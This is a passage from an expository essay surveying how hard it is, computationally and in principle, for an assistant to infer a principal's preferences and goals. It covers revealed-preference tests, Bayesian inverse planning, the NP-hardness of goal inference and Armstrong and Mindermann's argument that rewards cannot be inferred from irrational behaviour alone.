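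Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, found exactly where this problem becomes hard. With two goods, every cycle contains two purchases that directly contradict each other. The assistant can link each contradictory pair and look for the smallest set of purchases that touches every link. This is the Vertex Cover problem, which is NP-hard in general but can be solved in polynomial time here because the networks that arise from two goods are perfect graphs.

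With three goods, longer cycles can occur without any direct contradiction, as in the outings example. Boodaghians and Vetta prove that finding the fewest purchases to discard is then NP-complete. They use a reduction from a version of 3-SAT whose formulas can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines.

With many goods, the problem is equivalent to directed feedback vertex set, which asks for the fewest points to remove from a network of arrows so that no cycle remains. Any purchase record gives such a network. Conversely, Deb and Pai showed that any network of $n$ points can arise from $n$ purchases of $n$ goods. In purchase $i$, the principal takes one unit of good $i$, which costs 1, and every other good is free. To create an arrow from purchase $i$ to purchase $j$, we put none of good $i$ in bundle $j$, so that bundle $j$ would have cost nothing at the prices of purchase $i$. To prevent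 the arrow, we put in two units, so that bundle $j$ would have cost 2, which is more than the principal spent.

Because of this equivalence, approximation results for one problem also apply to the other. The best algorithm that Boodaghians and Vetta cite, by Paul Seymour, may discard more purchases than necessary by a factor of order $\log n \log\log n$. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below about 1.36. If the unique games conjecture is also true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant factor, even 100, on every record with many goods. The problem becomes easier to approximate when there are fewer goods.

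If the principal made only a few mistakes, computing an exact answer may still be feasible. Jianer Chen and colleagues proved in 2008 that directed feedback vertex set is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of points to remove.

### Surveys with an ideal point

The same split between exact and error-tolerant tests appears in surveys. Seror designed a survey method and used it to study the political preferences of French respondents. Each respondent answers the same $m$ questions in $n$ rounds, with a different linear constraint on the answers in each round. The analyst then looks for a single ideal point, or peak, and a concave utility function that is highest there and explains the answers in every round.

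For a given peak, the analyst works out which side of each constraint the peak is on and then applies a GARP test. With two sides per constraint, $n$ rounds could produce up to $2^n$ patterns to check. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, prove that with $m$ questions, at most $2(m+1)n$ patterns are relevant when the peak differs from every observed answer. The only other candidate peaks are the observed answers. With 10 questions and 20 rounds, the limit is 440 patterns instead of 1,048,576.

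The test arranges the answers in a tree that branches on one question at a time. It follows a candidate peak down the tree until the peak differs from all the remaining answers, and the gap where the peak falls determines the only pattern it could have. The number of gaps grows polynomially, so the whole test takes polynomial time.

If no single peak fits every round, the analyst can look for the largest share of rounds that one peak fits. This is a version of the Houtman–Maks index, which for purchases is the largest share that satisfies GARP. He and Hu prove that computing the survey version is NP-hard. Their reduction turns $T$ purchases into a survey with $2T+1$ rounds, of which $T+1$ only restrict where the peak can be. The largest consistent set of rounds is then $T+1$ larger than the largest consistent set of purchases. The survey's geometry rules out most patterns of sides, but it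 doesn't similarly limit which rounds may be mistakes.

### Several motives

Some inconsistent choices may reflect several motives instead of mistakes. In 2002, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proposed a model in which a principal has several rankings, called rationales, and each menu of options determines which one the principal uses. With enough rationales, the model fits any choices, since every menu could have its own. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, explain that the quantity of interest is therefore the number of rationales needed, which serves as a measure of how rational the behaviour is.

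Testing whether a single rationale explains every choice only requires looking for a cycle. Apesteguia and Ballester proved in 2010 that finding the minimum number of rationales is intractable, and Demuynck showed in 2011 that even deciding whether two are enough is NP-complete. With more than one rationale, the assistant has to decide which choices belong together, and the number of possible groupings grows exponentially.

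A more structured model applies the rationales in sequence. In the two-stage version, called shortlisting, the principal uses one rationale to eliminate options and another to choose from the rest. Suppose the principal chooses the concert over the museum, the museum over the boat trip, the boat trip over the concert, and the concert when all three are available. Shortlisting can explain these choices if the principal rules out the boat trip whenever the museum is available, and otherwise prefers the boat trip to the concert and the concert to the museum. Demuynck found a polynomial-time test for whether two rationales in sequence can explain a set of choices, but proved that testing for three or more is NP-complete.

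Choices that pass an efficient test can still have several explanations. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) lists 12 pairs of criteria that explain these four choices. It also considers two models of limited attention, in which the principal has a single ranking but overlooks some options. In one explanation based on limited attention, the principal likes the concert best but overlooks it when the only alternative is the boat trip. In another, the principal likes the museum best but overlooks it whenever the concert is available. An assistant could therefore defend any of the three outings as the principal's favourite, depending on the model it adopts.

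Akgün and Gerasimou also computed how many choices each model fails to explain, which is harder than the pass-or-fail test. With just four options there are about 7.2 million pairs of criteria, and with five about 12 billion. They used constraint programming, which rules out large groups of candidates by logical inference, instead of checking every pair. Their data came from members of a knitting website who chose between patterns for dresses or ponchos. Among the 82 participants whose dress choices didn't fit a single ranking, a limited-attention model explained 75 perfectly and shortlisting explained only 4. But the limited-attention models also fit randomly generated choices considerably better, so their success is weaker evidence. Analyzing both datasets took a few hours on a laptop.

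Other NP-complete tests have also proved manageable on real data. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) studies markets in which people trade houses without money. The problem is to decide whether any preferences would make an observed allocation stable, meaning that no group could do better by trading among themselves. This is NP-complete for one standard definition of stability, but the tests gave an answer for every market in the paper's empirical application within seconds.

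### Rewards with only a few values

Requiring every outcome to be worth either 1 or 0, as for a principal with yes/no wishes, can make rewards harder to infer, although such rewards might seem the easiest. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers someone who can say which policies are acceptable, or which policies are better than which others, and wants a reward function that agrees. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to its state and action. Each comparison between policies is therefore a linear inequality, so when rewards can take any real value, linear programming finds suitable ones if they exist.

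For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. A series of single-state improvements can turn any policy into an optimal one, so if the acceptable policies outperform all of these neighbours, they outperform every other policy.

The program also lets the assistant detect in polynomial time when no reward function of the usual kind works. Suppose a principal wants one aisle seat and one window seat on a return trip, in either order, and the state on the way back doesn't record which seat they had on the way out. A reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make either seat optimal on each flight. Two aisle seats or two window seats would then be optimal as well, so no such reward function can express what the principal wants.

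Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if every reward must be 0 or 1. Their proof covers comparisons between policies when rewards depend on the next state, and it again reduces a version of 3-SAT to the problem. The principal makes one decision, and each action leads at random to one of several final states. One reference action always earns a reward of 0, and another always earns 1. Each variable has a "true" state, a "false" state, and an action that leads to each state with probability one half. The principal ranks this action strictly between the two reference actions, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. Each clause, such as "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", has an action that leads with equal probability to the three matching states. The principal ranks this action above the reference action that earns 0, so at least one of the three states must have a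 reward of 1.

If rewards can take any value, giving every variable state a reward of one half satisfies every comparison, even when the formula has no solution. Restricting rewards to 0 and 1 rules out this assignment, so the assistant must solve the formula.

### When the principal solves a hard problem

Sometimes the set of possible answers remains convex, meaning that any average of two answers is also an answer, but there are too many inequalities to check. This can happen when the principal's own planning problem is hard. In a mixed-integer linear program, the planner maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, with some quantities restricted to whole numbers. Many scheduling and packing problems take this form. Given an observed plan and an estimate of the weights, the inverse problem is to find the weights closest to the estimate that would make the plan optimal. Without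 the estimate, weights of zero would be a trivial answer.

We can recast an example from *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (Bulut and Ralphs, 2021) as a choice of outings. The assistant estimates that each concert is worth 2 to the principal and each museum visit $-1$, so the best plan would be three concerts. The principal instead chooses three museum visits and no concerts. The smallest adjustment that makes this choice at least as good as three concerts gives both activities a weight of 0.5. But with these weights, three concerts and one museum visit would be better than the principal's plan. Adjusting again gives 0.4 for a concert and 0.6 for a museum visit, and no allowed plan beats the principal's under these weights. Each weight has changed by 1.6 from the original estimate.

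This procedure adds one inequality at a time, but in each round the assistant must solve the principal's planning problem for a new set of weights. Ahuja and Orlin showed in 2001 that if that problem takes polynomial time for all weights, so does the inverse problem under two standard measures of distance. For mixed-integer planning in general, Bulut and Ralphs prove that it is coNP-complete to decide whether any suitable weights lie within a given distance of the estimate.

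This problem isn't in NP, even though the weights look like a short proof. Checking them means showing that no allowed plan scores higher than the observed one, and there may be exponentially many plans. A "no" answer is easier to prove. In the example, the plan with three concerts and one museum visit is enough to show that no weights closer than 1.6 would work. More generally, a short list of plans can show that every set of weights within the given distance scores at least one listed plan above the observed one. Verifying that a given distance is exactly the smallest combines both tasks, and Bulut and Ralphs show that it is complete for D$^\text{P}$, a class that contains both NP and coNP.

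The inverse problem can be tractable even when the principal's problem is hard. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Computing one is believed to be intractable even for two players. But *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2013) shows that linear programming can find payoffs that would explain observed equilibria. If the strategies are known, checking that they form an equilibrium only requires comparing each player's strategy with each alternative action. In mixed-integer planning, by contrast, even checking that the observed plan is optimal is hard.

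Barman and colleagues also question whether we should explain behaviour by assuming that people have solved intractable problems. When goods are indivisible, finding the best bundle is NP-hard for some utility functions. But they cite a result that if $n$ observed choices among $d$ such goods fit some utility function, they also fit one that can be maximised in time proportional to $nd$. The result establishes only that a tractable explanation exists. Other utility functions may fit the same choices but lead to different choices in the future.

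## How hard is it to infer several goals at once from a few actions?

Many reward functions or rankings can explain the same choices, so an assistant needs a way to compare the explanations. Bayesian inverse planning compares them by probability. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a model of how people make sense of one another's behaviour. The observer starts with a prior probability for each goal and uses a model of planning to work out how likely the observed actions would be under that goal. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

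$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{goal}).$$

Inferring a principal's goals is easy when the principal pursues one goal at a time, but NP-hard when several goals can influence the same action.

### One goal at a time

In Baker and colleagues' model, a goal is a state that the principal wants to reach, and every step carries a penalty until they reach it. The principal usually takes the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, as in the maximum-entropy methods above.

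In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. At various points along the dot's path, they rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall, and others had a gap in the wall that offered a shortcut to B. Participants gave B a lower probability when the dot went around a wall with a gap than when it went around a solid one. Bayes' rule explains the difference, because someone heading for B would probably have used the gap, so $P(\text{detour} \mid B)$ is low.

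Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model: one with a single fixed goal, one in which the goal can change after any step, and one with subgoals on the way to a final goal. The version with changing goals best matched the ratings in this experiment.

We can draw all of these models as Bayesian networks. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences, and each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values its influencing variables can take. Here the goal and the current state influence the action, and the state and action influence the next state. The assistant sees the states and actions and looks for the most probable values of the goals.

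Suppose the principal has one of ten goals at each of 30 steps and can switch between steps. There are $10^{30}$ possible sequences of goals, but the assistant can find the most probable one without comparing them all. For each goal at the current step, it stores only the most probable sequence that ends with that goal. Extending these ten sequences by one step takes 100 comparisons, so the 29 extensions take 2,900. This works because earlier goals affect later ones only through the current goal.

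Treewidth measures how far a network is from this simple shape. To find it, we cover the network with overlapping groups of variables and arrange the groups in a tree. Variables that interact directly must share a group, and all the groups containing a given variable must be connected in the tree. The best arrangement is the one whose largest group is smallest, and the treewidth is that group's size minus one. Known algorithms find the most probable explanation in time exponential only in the treewidth. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues showed in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that groups of at most six variables suffice for all three maze models, however many steps the assistant observes.

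This result assumes that each variable has a limited number of values. Treating a whole wish list as a single goal would simplify the network, but with $k$ yes/no wishes that goal would have $2^k$ values. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, points out that merging variables this way only moves the exponential growth into the probability tables.

### Several reasons for one action

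Suppose instead that the principal has $k$ goals at once and any of them can influence any action. Blokpoel and colleagues prove by a reduction from 3-SAT that finding the most probable combination of goals is then NP-hard. Each logical variable becomes a yes/no goal with even prior odds, and each clause becomes an action that the principal takes exactly when at least one of the clause's three conditions holds.

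For example, suppose the assistant wonders about five wishes: to go by train ($T$), to start early ($E$), to keep the cost down ($C$), to have an early night ($N$) and to eat fish ($F$). It observes two actions. The principal turns down a cheap early flight, which they would do if they wanted the train, didn't want an early start, or didn't care about the cost. They also cancel dinner at an expensive fish restaurant, which they would do if they wanted to save money, wanted an early night, or didn't want fish. The two actions correspond to the formula

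$$(T \lor \lnot E \lor \lnot C) \land (C \lor N \lor \lnot F).$$

In the network, the table for the first action gives it a probability of 1 for seven of the eight combinations of $T$, $E$ and $C$. The probability is 0 only for a principal who wants an early start and a low price but not the train. The model allows every goal to influence every action, so the reduction fills in the tables so that the other goals make no difference. A chain of states joins the clauses. The first state is "true", and each later state is true only if the previous state and the latest action both are. The assistant observes "true" at every point, which is possible only if the goals satisfy every clause.

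Four of the 32 combinations of wishes fail to explain the refused flight, and a different four fail to explain the cancelled dinner. The other 24 are equally probable, at 1/24 each. The same construction works for a formula of any length, and a combination of goals has a positive probability exactly when it satisfies the formula. A fast method for finding the most probable combination would therefore find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. (Blokpoel and colleagues' proof gives every satisfying combination a probability of 1, which is correct only if there is just one. The error doesn't affect the result, because all that matters is whether the probability is zero.)

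Inferring the goals is still hard when the principal isn't perfectly predictable. Suppose they take an action with probability 0.9 if they have a reason for it and 0.1 if they don't. Every combination of goals is then possible, and the most probable one is the one that explains the most actions. Finding it means satisfying as many clauses as possible, which is also NP-hard.

### Which restrictions help?

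Limiting the number of values each variable can take doesn't help, because the reduction uses only yes/no variables. A long record doesn't necessarily help either, because most of its actions may reveal nothing about the goals.

The difficulty is less clear when the assistant sees only a few actions. Blokpoel and colleagues argue that inference is hard even from one action, because that action could depend on an entire formula. Their argument works only if the network can represent the action's probabilities more compactly than in a table, since a table for an action that depends on 40 goals needs about a trillion rows.

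Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, in *Intentional communication*, give a proof that works with ordinary tables. It starts from Clique, the problem behind the earlier example of choosing five outings that don't clash from a list of 1,000. Ten yes/no goals encode one outing's number in binary, so 50 goals encode all five. The assistant observes 14 actions, each of which depends on at most 20 goals. Four of the actions have positive probability only if the five outings are different and in list order, and each of the other ten has positive probability only if a particular pair of outings doesn't clash. In general, the number of actions depends only on how many outings the principal wants, so goal inference is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of actions. If FPT ≠ W[1], having few actions is not enough to make the problem fixed-parameter tractable.

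A small number of goals is enough, because the assistant can then try every combination, as with the refused packages.

Inferring many goals is easy if they interact in a simple way. Suppose the principal might have any of 40 wishes, which fall into eight groups of five, such as flights, hotels and food, and each action depends on the wishes in just one group. The assistant can solve each group separately by scoring 32 combinations, or 256 in total. If a further wish, to save money, affects every group, the assistant can solve all eight groups twice, once assuming the principal has that wish and once assuming they don't, which means scoring 512 combinations. The treewidth stays small no matter how many such groups there are.

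It is unclear whether low treewidth is also necessary. Kwisthout (2015) cites a proof that efficient inference in networks with arbitrary probabilities requires it, but the proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026.

### Are only the ambiguous cases hard?

Blokpoel and colleagues also conclude that inference is tractable when the most probable combination of goals has a probability close to 1. This result doesn't show that only ambiguous cases are hard. If it did, that would be convenient for an assistant, which might need to ask the principal about ambiguous cases anyway.

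The result comes from an algorithm by Hans Bodlaender and colleagues. In Kwisthout's survey, the relevant probability is the joint probability of the goals and the observed actions, which is the chance, before the assistant observes anything, that the principal would have exactly these goals and take exactly these actions. When this probability is at least $q$, a simple search is fast. The assistant fixes the variables one at a time, causes before effects, and drops any partial assignment whose probability falls below $q$. Partial assignments at the same stage are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and at most $1/q$ partial assignments remain at each stage.

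For example, suppose the assistant can predict each of 20 wishes with 99% confidence, and each of ten observed actions had a 95% chance given those wishes. The joint probability is $0.99^{20} \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.49$, so the search needs to keep at most two partial assignments. With 100 such actions, the joint probability falls to about 0.005 and the limit rises to about 200. Observing more actions can therefore weaken the guarantee even as it makes the assistant more certain of the principal's wishes.

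If each of the 20 wishes was equally likely to go either way, no wish list can have a joint probability above one in 1,048,576, and the search may be no faster than trying every list. This is true even if the record rules out every list but one, which then has a posterior probability (its probability given the record) of 1. Finding that list means solving a 3-SAT formula with a single solution. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that a fast algorithm for formulas with at most one solution would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

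Very ambiguous cases can also be easy. If the principal with 20 wishes has refused 20 random three-option packages, about 7% of all wish lists fit those refusals on average, so a few dozen random guesses will usually find one. Randomly generated 3-SAT formulas tend to be hardest to solve at around 4.3 clauses per variable, where they go from usually having a solution to usually having none. For 20 wishes, that would be about 85 refusals, although a computer can still try every list of that length.

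It may also be hard for the assistant to tell whether a case is ambiguous. In the example with the train and the fish restaurant, the assistant can easily find one combination that explains both actions, but it has to count all 24 to learn that its guess has a probability of only 1/24. Kwisthout reports that deciding whether any explanation has a posterior probability above a given threshold is PP-complete. The class PP contains NP, and its typical problem is to decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

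### Settling for a nearly best explanation

Cognitive scientists often respond to these results by saying that people only approximate the best explanation. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating can be NP-hard too. They cite proofs that it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest possible, or one whose probability given the evidence is at least $q$, for any fixed $q$ between 0 and 1.

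In the reduction from 3-SAT, a combination of goals that leaves any action unexplained has probability zero. Any combination whose probability is within a fixed factor of the highest must therefore satisfy the whole formula, however large the factor is.

The problem remains when actions are noisy and no probability is zero. With the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 above, each unexplained action divides a combination's probability by nine. A combination whose probability is within a factor of a million of the highest can therefore leave at most six more actions unexplained than the most probable combination does. If some combination explains all 1,000 actions in a record, an approximate answer this close must explain at least 994 of them. By Håstad's theorem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to explain more than seven eighths of the actions, unless P = NP.

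Guaranteeing even 51% of the wishes in the best list is as hard as finding the whole list. This matters because the assistant might care more about getting most of the wishes right than about the probability of the whole list. Suppose there are 20 wishes, and we add 1,000 copies of one of them, along with actions that are possible only if every copy matches the original. A method that gets 51% of the 1,020 wishes right must get at least 521 right. At most 20 of those are original wishes, so more than half of the copies are correct, and a majority vote among the copies gives the correct answer for the original wish. We can then fix that wish and repeat the procedure for the others, which gives us the whole list after 20 rounds.

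Finding an explanation guaranteed to rank among the best 1,000 is no easier than finding the best one. We can add ten wishes that don't affect any action, which turns every combination into 1,024 equally probable ones. If the formula has a solution, at least 1,024 combinations tie for first place, so any combination in the top 1,000 solves the formula.

An assistant could also start with a guess and keep improving it. Kwisthout reports that finding a better explanation than a given one is NP-hard, and that checking whether a given explanation is the best is coNP-complete. In the worst case, then, the assistant can't efficiently tell when to stop.

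One reply from researchers who model the mind as a sampler is that their programs, which draw random explanations in proportion to their probability, run quickly and match human judgments well. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that people probably use inexact shortcuts, but argue that such a program is fast and accurate only on some inputs, so an explanation of human speed should identify what those inputs have in common. Low treewidth is one candidate. Their demand seems fair, because success on a test with three possible goals in a maze is weak evidence that a program could handle a principal with 40 interacting wishes.

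Another reply is that people don't need the single most probable explanation. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2009 that a decision based on very few samples can be nearly as good as one based on the full set of probabilities. This reduces the number of samples a person needs, but even one sample can be hard to draw. In the reduction from 3-SAT, every combination with a positive probability satisfies the formula, so drawing one sample would mean finding a solution to the formula. Sampling programs can still help infer goals in practice, but they too need favourable inputs.

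### When the principal wants to be understood

So far, the principal has acted without considering what the assistant will infer. A principal who wants to be understood could choose more revealing actions. Van Rooij and colleagues model this with a sender and a receiver. The sender has communicative goals, which they want the receiver to recognise, and instrumental goals, which they pursue for other reasons. For example, the principal might mark a hotel as a favourite so that the assistant will book it, while also comparing prices for a friend.

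The receiver only has to infer the communicative goals, but this is also NP-hard. It becomes fixed-parameter tractable when there are few communicative goals and few instrumental goals. Having few communicative goals is not enough, because the receiver must consider every combination of instrumental goals that could have affected the sender's behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the problem can stay hard even when there is only one yes/no message and its meaning is almost certain. A simpler construction than theirs shows how. Suppose the message is "book this hotel", and "yes" and "no" are equally likely in advance. If the principal means "yes", the observed actions occur exactly when their instrumental goals satisfy a certain 3-SAT formula. If they mean "no", the actions occur only for one particular combination of instrumental goals, and then only 1% of the time. If all combinations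 are equally likely in advance and $s$ of them satisfy the formula, the odds of "yes" to "no" are $s$ to 0.01. A single solution therefore makes "yes" about 99% likely, and if there is no solution, the answer is certainly "no". The assistant will be nearly sure of the answer once it has the right probabilities, but to compute them it must find out whether the formula has a solution.

Low treewidth also no longer guarantees that inference is tractable when hidden goals must be averaged over. Kwisthout reports that finding the best values for some variables while averaging over others remains NP-hard in networks with a treewidth of at most two. This is a worst-case result, and de Campos (2020) found experimental signs in *Almost No News on the Complexity of MAP in Bayesian Networks* that some tree-shaped networks of yes/no variables may be tractable.

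According to van Rooij and colleagues, the receiver's task is also tractable when there are few instrumental goals and the message has low ambiguity. This result relies on the same kind of search as before, so it too requires a high joint probability of the message and the observed actions. A principal can more reliably make the assistant's task easier by conveying only a few wishes at a time and setting other errands aside meanwhile.

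The sender must find actions that achieve their instrumental goals and also lead the receiver to the right conclusion. This problem is also NP-hard, and it can be hard even when the receiver's problem is easy. With few goals of both kinds, the receiver can quickly interpret any sequence, but the sender may have to search through exponentially many sequences to find one that conveys the right message. If the sequence must also be short, the sender's problem is fixed-parameter tractable. With four possible actions and five steps, the sender can work out how the receiver would interpret each of the 1,024 sequences.

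These results assume that the receiver sees every relevant action and state, and that both parties know which goals are possible and how goals lead to actions. Communication is therefore intractable in the worst case even between parties who share a lot of knowledge. Van Rooij and colleagues suggest testing in the laboratory whether communication becomes much slower or less accurate when people handle more goals at once. In the model, the receiver can't ask what the sender meant. *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020) studies that possibility in conversation.

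It also matters whether we assume that the principal's beliefs are correct. A principal who ignores a cheap flight may dislike flying, or may wrongly believe that the flight has sold out. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) study an observer who knows the initial situation, sees a series of events, and must decide whether a statement about people's beliefs is true afterwards. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Someone believes a statement if it holds in every situation they consider possible, so nested statements about beliefs can reproduce the alternation between "for every" and "there is" that is typical of PSPACE problems. The problem is this hard even when the observer has a complete description of the initial situation and of how each event changes what people believe.

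## What if the principal's errors are unknown?

In the models so far, the assistant has known how the principal's wishes lead to actions. The principal chose perfectly, with a known amount of randomness, or with a known limit on how bad their mistakes could be. Without such knowledge, the assistant can't resolve some ambiguity about what the principal wants, even with more data or computing power.

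In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a principal as a reward function combined with a planner. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes the principal's skills, habits and biases. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs the observed policy for every reward function is enough.

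### Three principals who behave alike

Recall the principal who moves from hotel A to hotel B and stays there. Three quite different principals would do this:

| Planner | Reward in A | Reward in B | Hotel the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 0 | 1 | B |
| Always takes the worst action | 0 | −1 | A |
| Goes to B whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Neither in particular |

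When the assistant knew that the principal was rational, the behaviour at least ruled out a preference for A. Now it rules out nothing.

Observing the principal in other environments doesn't help either, although it can narrow down a rational principal's reward. Minimising $-R$ is the same as maximising $R$ in every environment, so the first two principals would always behave identically. The third could behave the same way by following a fixed rule for each environment.

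An assistant that doesn't know the principal's errors can have high regret, which is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the principal's true reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that when the true reward could be anything, every policy risks at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the assistant must book one of two hotels, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Choosing the wrong hotel can lose 2, while flipping a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no method can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, accepted by the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, includes a version of this theorem. A NeurIPS reviewer thought that this version added little to Everitt's, and that the paper's main contribution was a second result, about simplicity.

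### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, so an assistant might look for the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs a description of the object $x$. A standard simplicity prior gives an object a weight of about $2^{-K(x)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

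Their argument starts with a lower limit. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ produce the policy $\pi$, then a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy once we add an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$. If that instruction takes at most $c$ bits, then

$$K(p,R) \ge K(\pi) - c$$

for every pair that fits. No explanation of the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

Some useless explanations come close to this limit. A short addition to a program for the policy produces a planner that always follows the policy and a reward that is always zero. Another addition produces a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest reward, and a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. If each addition also takes at most $c$ bits, both pairs are within $2c$ bits of the simplest pair that fits.

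If a planner $p$ and reward $R$ fit the behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward. Define the planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so both pairs produce the same behaviour. They are also about equally complex, so even if the true pair were the simplest of all, a pair in which the principal wants exactly the opposite would be nearly as simple.

The last step is the conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the useless ones, because it must separate wishes from errors. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A description of behaviour only has to give the prices people would pay, but the true pair must also specify how much each price reflects the digits and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong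 and Mindermann argue that behaviour doesn't determine these answers. People disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures of complexity that penalize running time. These measures still do not exclude the useless pairs, because the planner that always follows the policy runs about as fast as the policy itself and so remains among the simplest.

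### Objections to the simplicity argument

The argument depends on the programming language. A pair's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be enormous. For example, the true pair is the simplest in a language designed so that the program "0" outputs it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which constructions like those above are short.

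Even short additions can matter, since under the standard prior an explanation that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable. The NeurIPS reviewer raised a related problem with the submitted version, which gave no upper limit on its constant, although the number of pairs it counted as "simplest" grew exponentially with that constant. The mirror image is harder to dismiss for its length, because replacing "maximise" with "minimise" and reversing the sign of each reward may not make a program any longer.

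Critics also question the conjecture. If human behaviour comes from something like goals and planning, the shortest program for the behaviour might work by computing them. The useless pairs, which are built from that program, would then be slightly longer than the true pair. Showing that the true pair is complex isn't enough to support the conjecture, because the behaviour is complex too.

Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, but they could instead assume an empty initial state and a "law" that lists every event. Preferring simpler theories seems to work well enough in physics. However, rival physical theories usually predict different results for some experiment, whereas all the pairs that fit a complete policy predict the same behavior in every possible situation and differ only on what would be good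 for the principal.

This answers the comparison with physics, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, simplicity may rule out the useless pairs, but the assistant would still need a reason to reject the mirror image.

### Assuming the principal is nearly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions. They concern what people want or what counts as rational, and observation alone can't supply them. People routinely agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

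A natural assumption is that the principal does fairly well by their own standards. In the hotel example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a principal who prefers A by an amount $d$ but always goes to B loses $9d$ in total. If the assistant assumes that the principal loses at most 0.9, then A can be better than B by at most 0.1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the assumed limit is 18, every reward function remains possible. The linear program for imperfect demonstrators needs such a limit as an input, and the assistant can't infer it from behaviour alone.

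In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the planner using such assumptions. They simulated 12 principals moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One principal planned perfectly. The others included some who gave in to nearby temptations, one who looked only a few steps ahead, and two who misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Half of the 12 also chose partly at random.

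Shah and colleagues assumed that each principal planned in the same way on every grid. For one method, they also assumed that the rewards were known in some tasks. They trained a network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. For the other method, they assumed that the principal was nearly rational. They started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the principal's behaviour.

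The score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by using the inferred rewards. The average score across the 12 principals was 89.5% with some known rewards and 86.4% with the near-rationality assumption. Networks that treated every principal as perfect scored 67.0%, and those that treated every principal as perfect apart from random errors scored 79.7%.

When Shah and colleagues adjusted the network and rewards together without first training the network to imitate a perfect planner, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted behaviour better. For the perfect principal, it predicted 72% of actions correctly on grids with new walls, against 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. So an assistant can't rely on accurate predictions as a sign that it understands what the principal wants.

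Learning the planner introduced errors, because the network planned only approximately. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that treated every principal as perfect. For the principal who was perfect, it scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results support this only for principals who didn't choose at random. The exact planner scored higher than the network in all six of those cases but lower in five of the six with random choices, and it scored 8.7% for a principal who was perfect apart from random errors. The experiment used a network design from 2016, so the size of the network's errors is mainly of historical interest.

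### Known rewards and several environments

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also describes using tasks with known rewards to learn how rewards lead to behaviour. Someone must say what the principal wanted in those tasks, and the approach assumes that the principal makes the same errors in other tasks. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong, because people may use different mental shortcuts for different tasks. For example, a principal who chooses flights well may still badly misjudge how long it takes to pack.

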